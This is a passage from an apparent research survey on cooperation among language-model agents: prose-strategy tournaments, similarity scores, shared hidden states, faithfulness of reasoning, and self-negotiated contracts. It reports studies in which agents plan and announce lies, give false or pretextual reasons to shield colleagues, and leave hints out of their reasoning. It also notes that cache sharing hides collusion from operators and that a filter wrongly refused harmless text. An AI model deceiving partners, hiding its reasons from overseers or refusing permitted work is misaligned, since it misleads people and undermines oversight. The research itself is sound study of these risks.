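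Glass wrote up the results for nine strategies. The counts below include each strategy's meeting with itself.

| Strategy | Shares with | Shares given | Shares received | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | those that would share with it | 8 | 8 | 59.06 |
| Cooperation coalition | cooperators, unless they are too generous | 3 | 7 | 59.01 |
| Chivalry | those that would share with someone who always shares | 5 | 7 | 57.65 |
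| Conditional cooperator | those that follow a norm of reciprocity | 7 | 7 | 56.30 |
| Anti-exploiter | those that seem cooperative or kind | 8 | 7 | 55.62 |
| Universalizability | those whose copies would share with each other | 8 | 7 | 55.62 |
| Intelligence | those whose decisions depend on the recipient in a non-trivial way | 7 | 6 | 52.86 |
| Generous | everyone | 9 | 5 | 48.08 |
| Selfish | no one | 0 | 1 | 40.43 |

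A strategy that gave and received nothing would score nine times 4.111, or 37.0. Each share given lowers this by 0.677 and each share received raises it by 3.434. Selfish keeps everything in all nine of its turns as dictator but receives only one share, from Generous, and finishes last. Mirror narrowly beats the coalition because the coalition gains 3.38 by giving five fewer shares but loses 3.43 by receiving one fewer.

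Reading accurately wasn't enough to avoid exploitation. Anti-exploiter, Universalizability and Intelligence all share with the coalition, which takes from all three. Their rules check whether the coalition seems cooperative, whether its copies would share with one another and whether its decisions depend on the recipient, all of which are true. Unlike Mirror's rule, none of them checks what the coalition would do to the agent applying the rule. As with DupocBot and CupodBot, the outcome depends heavily on what the reader checks for.

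The coalition also clashes with Chivalry, although both share with cooperators and punish selfishness. The coalition takes from Generous because Generous rewards selfish strategies. Chivalry takes from anyone who would take from Generous, so it takes from the coalition, which in turn classes Chivalry as overly generous. Kokotajlo's two AIs that go to war over the definition of bullying have much the same problem. Each can read the other correctly and still conclude that the other deserves punishment.

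In a simulated population with strong selection, this dispute determines which strategies survive. About 80% of 2,000 random starting mixtures ended up split equally among Mirror, the coalition and Conditional cooperator, and Generous nearly disappeared. In the other 20%, Chivalry survived and protected Generous. Total payoffs in the two outcomes differed by only 0.3%.

These results may not carry over to other games and players. Glass chose the nine strategies, only one of which is purely selfish, and a different set could change the ranking. It is also still a Nash equilibrium for every author to submit Selfish. The results also depend on how the agents value money. If 60 is worth exactly twice as much to them as 30, sharing creates no surplus, because the recipient gains only what the dictator loses. Glass finds that cooperation wins when a half share is worth more than half the value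 of the whole, and that Selfish takes over when it is worth less.

### Share if they would share with me

Mirror's rule is circular when Mirror plays a copy of itself. Each shares if the other would, so both sharing and both taking are consistent with the rule. Further reasoning doesn't settle which will happen, because each step leads back to the same question. DupocBot avoids a similar circularity through Löb's theorem, and εGroundedFairBot avoids it by occasionally cooperating without checking what the other agent would do.

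Glass prints the judge's reasoning from a case in which Mirror is the dictator and Universalizability the recipient. The judge first asks what Universalizability would do if the roles were reversed. That strategy would imagine a population of Mirrors and ask whether they share with one another, which raises the same circular question. The judge then compares Mirror with tit for tat, observes that two tit-for-tat players cooperate, and says the symmetry gives no reason for defection to emerge. It concludes that the Mirrors would share, so Universalizability would share with Mirror, and Mirror therefore shares.

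This doesn't follow logically, because symmetry gives no more reason for sharing to emerge than for taking. Glass accepts that logic alone doesn't settle the case, but defends the decision as a reading of what the author probably meant. Someone who writes "I will treat you as you would treat me" most likely has in mind tit for tat, which starts by cooperating. The judge is in effect using a shared understanding of the words to choose between two equilibria.

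This may be an advantage of prose over code, since a program runs as written, regardless of what its author meant. But in Glass's game, one disinterested judge interprets both strategies. Two agents interpreting the strategies themselves would have to resolve the circularity in the same way, and each would earn more from an interpretation in which it takes and the other shares.

### How often do readers disagree?

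Glass had two other models judge all 81 pairings again. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with the original decisions in 79 cases and Claude Fable 5 in 78, and the two agreed with each other in about 94% of cases. At least two of the three judges supported every original decision. The judges disagreed about five pairings, none of which was Mirror against itself.

In the disputed cases, the judges disagreed about how to classify a strategy. They differed over whether Intelligence follows a norm of reciprocity if it merely rewards decisions that depend on the recipient, whether Anti-exploiter and Universalizability are too generous for the coalition, and how Chivalry and Conditional cooperator should classify each other. In these cases neither document is false, and a reasonable reader could choose either classification.

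A strategy loses much more when others misread it than when it misreads them. It loses 0.677 when it wrongly shares, but 3.434 each time others wrongly take it for a defector. Authors therefore have a strong reason to write rules that different readers will apply in the same way. Safety filters can also misread harmless text. Claude Fable 5's filters mistook Chivalry's document for a cybersecurity risk and declined eight rounds, so an older Claude model had to judge them instead.

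Glass treats this as noise in an otherwise reliable process, which seems fair for nine honest documents totalling about 500 words. The tournament banned secret handshakes and didn't test long documents or authors who tried to disguise a selfish strategy as a reciprocal one.

### Cooperating on a similarity score

An agent may see only a score for how similar the other agent is to it, as in the theory of similarity-based cooperation described earlier. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues tested how nine models respond to such a score in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets 0. The prompt gave a percentage for how similar the other agent's decision-making was to the model's own, and stated that the other agent had the same information.

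Without a score, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time. With one, their behaviour diverged:

| Model | Cooperation as the score rises from 0% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | rises from never to always, with the switch complete at a score between 60% and 80% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | peaks at 70% when the score is 80%, then falls back to zero |
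| GPT-5.4 mini | never cooperates |
| GPT-4o | mixes both actions at every score, cooperating slightly more as it rises |

The figures come from only ten samples per model at each score, but the differences are too large to be chance.

Many of the models treated the score *s* as the probability that the other agent would make the same choice, and assumed that it would otherwise defect. Cooperating is then worth 2*s* and defecting is worth 1, so cooperating is better when *s* is above 50%. A few models assumed that the other agent would otherwise make the opposite choice. Defecting is then worth *s* + 3(1 − *s*), and the threshold rises to 75%. When the researchers raised the payoff for mutual cooperation to 5 or 10 and adjusted the other payoffs accordingly, the threshold under the first assumption fell from 50% to 20% or 10%. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma began cooperating at much lower scores,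 as expected from this calculation.

This is the evidential reasoning described earlier, which can favour cooperation where Stackelberg reasoning favours defection. In their written reasoning, the models nearly always mentioned maximising their own payoff and rarely mentioned total welfare. But in GT-HARMBENCH, concern for everyone's welfare was associated with good outcomes. So models can cooperate for different reasons, depending on what the prompt emphasises.

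The effect was weaker with more players. In a three-player game about contributing to a common pool, only Gemini contributed at high rates. DeepSeek and Gemma never contributed more than 42% of the time, and Claude stopped contributing altogether. In the Stag Hunt, where models mostly chose the stag anyway, low scores made them more cautious.

In Chicken, most scores made the models swerve more often. But when the score was 0%, Gemma always went straight and Gemini swerved only 70% of the time. Some reasoned that a completely different agent wouldn't choose the same action, so going straight was safe. Two copies of Gemma that both received this score would crash every time.

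### A score that measures nothing

Which test the score came from hardly changed how much the models cooperated. Kundu and colleagues told them that it was based on one of ten tests, ranging from moral dilemmas to a questionnaire about career interests. Two of the tests were sequences of random coin tosses or die rolls, so their scores carried no information about either agent. Gemini and Claude cooperated because of these scores anyway. Only DeepSeek and Gemma recognised them as noise, and even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score was 100%.

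The prompt's wording affected the models' choices more than it should have. When the prompt gave the same information as a percentage of *difference*, Claude always defected, and Gemma cooperated only when the difference was zero. Some models even cooperated when told that a score existed but wasn't available.

An agent that wants to exploit others could therefore try to obtain or invent a high similarity score. In the theory, similarity supports cooperation because an agent that changes its behaviour also becomes visibly less similar. A score based on coin tosses, or on how two agents answered a personality test last week, doesn't change when one of them decides to defect, so the defection is an undetectable deviation of the kind described earlier.

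The researchers also produced real scores for five of the models, using four tests. Some scores measured how often two models gave the same answers. For others, a model read the other's answers, its explanations or both, and rated how similar they were. The models then played the Prisoner's Dilemma knowing only the score. Kundu and colleagues report average payoffs, but in this game the average is always 1 plus the share of choices that were cooperative, so their results convert directly:

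| Basis of the score | Moral dilemmas | Personality | Decision theory | Expert exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often the answers matched | 73% | 71% | 43% | 2% |
| Rating after reading answers | 67% | 40% | 71% | 41% |
| Rating after reading explanations | 70% | 80% | 62% | 57% |
| Rating after reading both | 73% | 63% | 55% | 62% |

The highest average, 80%, could reflect one agent exploiting the others rather than mutual cooperation. The average would be 80% if GPT-5.4 mini always defected and the other four always cooperated, in which case GPT would get 3 from each of them and leave them with nothing.

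The last column is the most informative. On the expert exam, the models' answers matched so rarely that they almost never cooperated on the basis of the match rate. After reading each other's explanations, they rated themselves as much more similar and cooperated more than half the time. The ratings depended more on which model gave them than on which model it had read. Reading another model's reasoning evidently led these models to rate themselves as more alike, whether or not they would have reached the same conclusions.

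### Reading another agent's reasoning before acting

That experiment is the closest to a direct test of what happens when one agent reads another's chain of thought, but it still falls short because the models read explanations of exam answers, not reasoning about the game. When they played, they had only a number on which to base their choices. No published experiment seems to have had two agents with different interests play a game in which one reads the other's reasoning about that game before choosing.

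Such an experiment wouldn't be hard to design. In Bagwell's game, a model playing the leader should choose S and earn 5 if it knows the follower will read its reasoning and it can't change its mind afterwards. If nobody reads its reasoning, it should choose C and earn 4. Comparing the two conditions would show whether models take into account that their reasoning is being read, which is the core of Stackelberg reasoning. A third condition, in which the leader can reconsider after the follower has read its reasoning, would show whether followers can tell an intention from a commitment.

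Researchers often read models' private reasoning. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), models chose between restraint and attack and kept logs that the other players couldn't see. When the players could exchange public messages, the models' reasoning in these logs shifted from maximising the payoff of a single round to maintaining an understanding that everyone would cooperate. In many of the logs, they wrote about reassurance and the danger of betraying an established pattern. In another version, with three players, Claude Sonnet had by round 10 identified that round as a natural point for everyone to defect.

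If the other players could have read that log, they would have had a reason to attack first. Reading the earlier logs might instead have assured them that the others meant to keep the peace. The experiment doesn't show which effect would be stronger, because the players couldn't read one another's logs.

### Sharing hidden states

Some systems pass on a model's internal state instead of text. As a language model reads and writes, each of its layers stores a set of numbers for each piece of text. The model uses these stored numbers, called the *key-value cache*, to produce what comes next. A second copy of the model that receives the cache can continue as though it had read and written the earlier text itself.

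*Agent Primitives* (2026) describes a system that places one agent's cache next to the cache of the other agent's instructions, layer by layer, and renumbers the positions so that they form a single sequence. The experiments used only agents built on the same model, because the numbers in another model's cache wouldn't mean the same thing. Other systems try to get around this limit. According to *A Token/KV-Cache Communication Media Selection and Resource Allocation Strategy for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026), one learns a mapping from one model's cache to another's, and another, called Interlat, sends the final layer's hidden states directly.

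An agent can also reason without writing anything. In *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026), four copies of a model work in sequence. Each of the first three performs a fixed number of reasoning steps by feeding its hidden states back into itself, adds the results to the cache and passes the whole cache to the next copy. Only the fourth writes an answer in words.

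This can improve results on shared tasks. *When Latent Agents Lie* (2026) tested a small model, Qwen3-4B, on problems in which several specialists each hold part of the evidence and a coordinator has to combine it. Passing on the full cache gave more accurate answers than exchanging text and cut the estimated time per problem from 3.0 to 2.4 seconds. But the agents had to transfer an average of about 279 megabytes per problem, and they still answered only about a third of the problems exactly right.

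In all of these systems the agents are working toward the same answer, so none gains by misleading another or withholding information. The results show that hidden states can carry useful information, but not that two agents with different interests would cooperate more if they shared their hidden states.

Such agents may not want to exchange caches. A cache may contain private information that the sender can't easily remove, such as the lowest offer it would accept. The receiver also takes a risk, because the cache becomes part of its own working memory rather than a separate message that it can evaluate. Nor does receiving a cache show that the sender is committed to anything, since the sender could keep thinking after sending it, or could run the model on a different prompt and send that cache instead.

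Operators who want to prevent collusion have another reason for caution, because they can read a message that two agents exchange in English but could learn very little from 279 megabytes of numbers without special tools.

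## Do visible plans and reasoning show what an agent will do?

Suppose an agent in the Stag Hunt reads that its partner will hunt stag, so it hunts stag too, but gets nothing because the partner hunts hare. The partner may have lied about its plan or changed its mind after writing it. Or its written reasoning may have had little to do with how it chose.

These cases need different remedies. Access to the partner's private plan would expose a lie, and a binding commitment would prevent a change of mind. But if the written reasoning didn't produce the action, reading more of it may not help.

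### Planning one thing and announcing another

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, had language models write a private plan before they announced anything, which let the researchers tell planned lies from changes of mind. Five agents played ten rounds of a game, and each round had three stages:

1. Each agent privately wrote down which action it intended to take and what it would announce.
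2. The agents announced their intended actions in turn, each seeing the announcements made before its own.
3. Each agent saw all the announcements and privately chose its action.

The agents then learned what everyone had done and scored each other's trustworthiness from 1 to 5. Each agent saw its own scores again when it planned the next round.

The researchers tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick on six games, with 20 runs for each combination of game and group. When all five agents were the same model, how often they broke their announcements depended heavily on the game:

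| Model | Game with few broken announcements | Game with many |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Weakest Link, 15.3% | Diner's Dilemma, 96.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Weakest Link, 0% | Volunteer's Dilemma, 61.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Tragedy of the Commons, 10.2% | El Farol Bar, 98.6% |

In the Weakest Link, everyone's reward depends on whoever makes the least effort, so an agent has little to gain by misleading the others. In the Diner's Dilemma, five diners each order a cheap or an expensive meal and split the bill equally. With the payoffs used here, ordering the expensive meal gains a diner 3.8 points and lowers the score of each of the other four by 1.2. Everyone gets 3 points if all order the cheap meal and 2 if all order the expensive one, so the game is a five-player Prisoner's Dilemma.

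In the conditions with the most deception, agents had planned more than 90% of their broken announcements. They wrote privately that they would announce one action and take the other, and then did so. An observer who could see these private plans would usually have predicted the agents' actions correctly, even though almost all the announcements in these conditions were false.

This doesn't show that agents should read each other's plans, because the prompt told the models that nobody else would see the plan. If others could read it, an agent that wanted to deceive them would have a reason to put the false story in the plan too. The researchers also reminded each model of its plan just before it acted, which probably made it more likely to follow the plan.

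A broken announcement isn't always an attempt to exploit someone. In the Diner's Dilemma, groups of five Llama agents and groups of five GPT-5.2 agents both broke their announcements almost every time. The Llama agents announced the expensive meal but ordered the cheap one, and averaged 2.99 points each. The GPT-5.2 agents announced the cheap meal but ordered the expensive one, and got 2 points each.

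### A promise to one model, cheap talk to another

In the Diner's Dilemma, a single Llama agent averaged 0.82 points when it played with four GPT-5.2 agents, which averaged 2.37. With four Claude agents, Llama averaged 0.02 and the Claude agents averaged 2.62. These averages are what we would expect if the GPT and Claude agents always ordered the expensive meal, while Llama ordered the cheap one 31% of the time with GPT and 52% of the time with Claude. The gap in scores appeared in the first round and lasted for all ten.

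Shi and colleagues conclude that Llama treats other agents' announcements as binding and orders the cheap meal when they say they will order it, whereas GPT and Claude treat announcements as cheap talk. Llama did even worse when it announced last, after hearing everyone else, which supports this conclusion. But when Llama played with copies of itself, each agent heard the others announce the expensive meal and ordered the cheap one anyway, so trust in announcements can't be the whole explanation. The payoff gaps were also much smaller in the other games, where following another agent's announcement doesn't give that agent points so directly.

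*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' promises with their actions in a *public goods game*. In each round, five agents received 20 tokens each and chose how many to put into a shared pool. The pool grew by 60% and was split equally, so a contributor got back 0.32 tokens for each token it put in. The researchers counted a promise as broken if the contribution differed from it by more than 5 tokens or 25%.

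Qwen Plus made 143 explicit promises and broke 13.3% of them, far more than any of the other five models. When agents could talk only in public, the deceptive share of its promises rose to 33.5%. With a manager who could punish and reward agents, Qwen contributed in 56% to 76% of rounds, up from 0%, but 13% to 33% of its promises were still deceptive. When punishment was anonymous, most of the models became more deceptive, including GPT-4o, which had been completely honest but now misled the others 2.4% of the time.

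Public messages still increased cooperation, raising the average share of rounds in which agents contributed from 59% to 92% when there was no manager. Standard theory predicts no effect, because contributing nothing is the dominant choice whatever anyone announces. Announcements can therefore help language models cooperate even though some announcements are false.

### Plans that were honest when written

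GPT-5.2 behaved differently in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where at least one player must make a sacrifice or everyone loses. It had planned only 4.5% of its broken announcements. In about 28% of all cases, it planned one action, announced it honestly and then took the other. The rate of broken announcements rose from 10% in the first round to between 33% and 38% by the fifth.

Shi and colleagues think that GPT learned to rely on other agents' willingness to volunteer. If so, it was making a best reply, because an agent gains nothing by volunteering once someone else is certain to. Reading GPT's private plan would not have revealed this reliance, since the plan was accurate until GPT saw the other agents' announcements. GPT could gain by waiting to commit until it had read all of them, unlike an agent in a commitment race, which gains by committing before it reads anything.

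### Giving a reason that isn't the real one

Agents also have to explain themselves when they negotiate. In *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026), personal AI agents divide two tasks among four colleagues in a simulated workplace. Bob has to work on the first task with one of two data scientists, Alice or Carol. Both have told friends in confidence that they refuse to work with Bob because of repeated harassment. Their agents know this from private messages and have instructions not to reveal such information, but another agent keeps asking them for reasons.

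The situation resembles the game of Chicken, because each data scientist's agent does best if the other gives way, and if neither does, nobody joins Bob. In 65 of the 70 runs with open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), both agents held out for the second task. Only 11 of those runs ended with both tasks properly staffed.

Of the 135 agents that tried to avoid Bob, 107 misled the others about their reasons. Forty-one made false claims, such as saying that Alice was well prepared for a task she had privately said she would fail at. The other 66 said nothing false but presented another true consideration as their real reason.

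In another version of the experiment, a colleague asked to meet Alice at 4 pm, the only time Bob was free, which gave Alice's agent an excuse not to meet him. In 8 of 10 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol said Alice couldn't join Bob because of the 4 pm meeting and presented the meeting as fixed. When Alice had no wish to avoid Bob, the agents tested asked the colleague to move the meeting, or declined the time, in 58 of 62 runs. Like a driver in Chicken who pretends to have thrown away the steering wheel, an agent using this excuse looks committed but can undo the commitment at any time.

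The agents' private reasoning would have exposed many of these excuses. In all 14 examined runs where open-weight models used the 4 pm meeting as a fixed excuse, the agents named Bob in their reasoning as the real obstacle. But all 41 agents that made false claims in the main experiment had read the facts that contradicted them, and only 20 acknowledged in their reasoning that the claim was false. Eighteen of those 20 then talked themselves out of the doubt. One first reasoned that calling Carol strong for the task would contradict her own assessment, but concluded that saying so was "not a lie".

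Adding an instruction never to lie didn't make the agents' messages more honest. Among 100 agents, 28 made false claims with the instruction and 30 without it, but the number of false claims that the agent's reasoning didn't acknowledge rose from 9 to 16. The researchers consider this a small effect. If it is real, the instruction made the agents' reasoning less revealing.

Taraz and colleagues also report that, in their private reasoning, agents doubted one another's stated motives. This makes coordination harder even for an honest agent, because the others may dismiss its true reasons as excuses. Offers of help had little effect. Of 180 agents, 31 offered the other data scientist a favour, but the other agent cited such an offer as a reason for giving way in only one run.

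### How often does reasoning leave out what mattered?

Researchers often test whether reasoning is faithful by planting a hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a version in which a model answers a multiple-choice question, then sees it again with an added line saying, for example, that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the model's reasoning mentions the hint.

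In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned hints it had used only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight models and 498 questions. In the 10,276 cases where a model switched to the hinted answer, its reasoning acknowledged the hint 69.7% of the time on average. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size made little difference. Models acknowledged 79% of hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answers, 54% of those attributed to an expert, and 36% of those presented as the model's own earlier answer.

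These figures don't show that models have become more faithful. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75% in Young's test, almost twice its earlier result, but Young used more explicit hints and broader criteria for what counted as acknowledging one. Classifying the same answers differently raised the overall average from 69.7% to 82.6%.

How much a reader learns also depends on which text they see. Using a rougher keyword search, Young found that models mentioned the hint about 87.5% of the time in their private thinking but only 28.6% of the time in their answers. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its private thinking and in none of its answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports a similar pattern in 10,506 cases, with 55.4% of hints appearing only in the private thinking and 11.8% appearing nowhere. An agent dealing with another company's model will often see only the answer,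 or at best a summary of the thinking.

Even if a model's written reasoning leaves out a hint that influenced it, another agent may still be able to predict the model's next action. A model that switches to B because of a hint still writes that the answer is B. The omission matters when the reader wants to know what the model would have done without the hint. An agent that relies on a conditional commitment such as "I will cooperate if you do" needs this kind of knowledge, because it must know what the other would do in each case. Unfaithful reasoning is therefore a bigger problem for conditional cooperation than for a follower replying to a leader.

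The hint test may also exaggerate the problem. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well, but that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. If so, reasoning should be more informative in a complicated game, where the model has to work out each reply in writing, than in Hi-Lo, where the model can see the answer immediately.

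### Can another model use an explanation?

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on what a model can learn from another model's explanation. One model answered a question, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. A second model then predicted, with and without seeing the explanation, how the first would answer a similar question with one or two details changed.

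The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement in readers' accuracy the explanation provided. If A is the accuracy without the explanation and B the accuracy with it, the score is (B − A) / (1 − A). A reader whose accuracy rises from 70% to 79% gains 9 of a possible 30 points, for a score of 30%. Average scores ranged from 11% to 37% across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, and reasoning traces also helped readers.

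Some explanations made prediction worse. Depending on the model, about 6% to 15% of them led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, a car could continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Explanations helped least in moral dilemmas like this one, with an average score of 6%, compared with 43% for questions about diabetes. Bargaining between agents often raises similar questions of fairness, so explanations may be less useful there than the overall average suggests.

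Much of the benefit may not come from the model's knowledge of itself. Replacing each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer lowered the score by only 2 to 4 percentage points (from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family, for example). A reader could therefore get most of the benefit by asking another model why someone might give that answer.

Randomness also limits prediction. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that the same model can give different answers and explanations for the same input. Mayne and colleagues estimated that a reader who knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every question would still score only 78%. The actual score was 36%, so randomness explains only part of the shortfall.

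Even a small improvement in prediction could decide whether two agents cooperate if it moves the reader's confidence past a threshold like the one in the Stag Hunt. But the models in this study had no reason to mislead their readers, and the researchers leave open whether explanations from models that did would help as much.

An agent also can't easily look up how reliable another model's reasoning is. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), no leading developer publishes a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some results but measure faithfulness differently. Google DeepMind has studied faithfulness in separate research but doesn't systematically report such tests in its frontier safety reports.

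### Does a record of past conduct repair trust?

An agent that can't trust what others write could rely on what they have done before. In *When Agents Lie*, all agents saw the results of each round, which sometimes made them more honest. Groups of Claude agents playing the Diner's Dilemma broke every announcement in the first round, but only 6% in the second and between 12% and 28% after that. Groups of GPT-5.2 agents kept breaking at least 90% of theirs.

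More honesty didn't always bring more cooperation. When one Claude agent played with four GPT agents, nearly all of them initially announced the cheap meal and ordered the expensive one. By the fourth round they were all truthfully announcing the expensive meal, and their trust scores had risen from about 1.3 to about 4. The agents had learned to believe each other's announcements, so they expected nobody to cooperate. They still ordered the expensive meal every time and got 2 points each.

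In *When Transparency Backfires*, Baltaji and Varshney (2026) tested disclosure in 4,320 five-player games of 15 rounds each. In each round, every player received 10 points and decided how many to contribute to a shared pool. One player was the leader throughout and could fine the others. In most versions, players could also send the leader private payments, and the leader could accept a payment and still fine the sender. The players in each game were all copies of one model, either GPT-5.6 Luna or Claude Haiku 5.5, except that in some games one player was an adversary programmed to contribute nothing and offer the leader one point per round.

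With disclosure, everyone could see past contributions, offers to the leader, the leader's decisions to accept or refuse, and fines. This table shows how disclosure changed the group's total earnings in games that allowed payments. An asterisk marks differences unlikely to be due to chance.

| Model and leader's instructions | No adversary | One adversary |
|---|---|---|
| GPT: maximise own earnings | −7.3%* | −15.2%* |
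| GPT: also maximise the group's earnings | −1.5% | −12.4%* |
| GPT: put the group's earnings first | −2.0% | −3.5% |
| Claude: maximise own earnings | +3.7% | −4.5%* |
| Claude: also maximise the group's earnings | +0.8% | −6.1%* |
| Claude: put the group's earnings first | +9.1%* | −8.6%* |

Disclosure had mixed effects when there was no adversary and lowered earnings in every case when there was one. In the GPT groups, leaders were lenient towards players who paid them. Without disclosure, a leader told to maximise its own earnings fined players who contributed nothing an average of 7.7 points, but only 1.8 points if they had offered a payment.

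These fines make bribery worthwhile. Suppose each point in the pool returns half a point to every player. A player who keeps all 10 points gains 5, and a fine of 7.7 turns that gain into a loss. But a player who keeps all 10, offers a one-point bribe and is fined 1.8 still has a net gain of 2.2.

Disclosure let the other players see that the adversary's tactic worked. In the GPT groups with an adversary, the other players' offers to the leader were 9 to 16 times as high as without disclosure, and their contributions fell by about half under two of the three sets of instructions. Disclosure did help players predict the leader, but because the leader took bribes, their best response was to offer them.

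In the Claude groups, players almost never offered bribes, and leaders showed no comparable leniency to those who did. Disclosure still reduced contributions under two of the three sets of instructions when an adversary was present. Baltaji and Varshney suggest that seeing someone contribute nothing was enough to discourage the others, even when the leader punished that player.

The experiment disclosed other players' contributions and the leader's decisions together, so it can't separate the effects of seeing each. The players also had no way to replace a corrupt leader. The game disclosed only actions, not the leader's reasoning or the notes that others attached to their payments, so the results don't show whether reading these would have helped or done further damage.

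### Contracts instead of mind-reading

An enforceable agreement may make an agent's behaviour predictable without anyone having to read its reasoning. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, tested whether language models can write such agreements for themselves.

Two players each try to cross a board of red and blue squares, and each move uses up a chip of the matching colour. One starts with mostly red chips and the other with mostly blue, so they often need each other's help. A player who reaches the goal gets 20 points plus 5 for each chip left over, and a player who doesn't gets nothing.

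In the basic version, players can promise to pay for some of each other's moves, but the game doesn't enforce these promises. Six models failed to keep 32% of them on average, sometimes because they had run out of chips. The rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B.

The researchers then let the players negotiate a contract before their first move. In one version, a separate model turned the agreement into code that listed the squares each player would pay for. The game made these payments automatically, and a player who couldn't pay scored zero. This raised the players' combined score from 77% to 89% of the maximum. On boards where neither player could finish alone, both finished 79% of the time, compared with 61% without a contract.

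Contracts in ordinary language did worse than no contract, with both players finishing only 46% of the time on the same boards. A model acting as judge read the whole negotiation at each turn and decided whether the contract covered a move. The main problem seems to have been overconfidence in the contract, although prose strategies can also fail because readers classify them differently. Under both kinds of contract, players agreed on about 2.6 payments per game but needed four between them. Players with a contract in code more often made up the difference with further trades. Those with a contract in ordinary language accepted only half as many, and when they refused one, they usually said that the contract made it unnecessary.

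Contracts were also less useful to a player who didn't need help. On some boards, the red player could finish alone and score 70, while the blue player couldn't score any points without help. Contracts written in code raised the blue player's average score by 68% but made no significant difference to the red player's.

The scoring rules suggest why. If each player pays for one of the other's moves, the red player still scores 70 and has no reason to agree. If the blue player pays for two moves and the red player for one, both gain, with red scoring 75 and blue 65. But in 49% of contracts on these boards, the two players agreed to pay for equal numbers of moves. The models could write enforceable contracts, but they often missed terms that would have benefited both sides.

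Baltaji and Varshney cite further evidence for contracts, a 2026 benchmark by Tewolde and colleagues in which contracts and mediators were the most effective ways of getting language models to cooperate. But Wyse and colleagues paired each model only with a copy of itself, and most models played each board once. Two models from different companies might interpret the same negotiation differently, as Llama and GPT may have done with announcements. The game's code also enforced the contracts perfectly and at no cost. Outside a game, someone has to check whether each agent has kept the agreement and penalise those that haven't.

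The agents must also agree on terms. In Cobben and colleagues' version of Chicken, a prompt that described a binding contract made crashes more common. A contract that specifies who will swerve would prevent the crash, but each driver wants the other to swerve.
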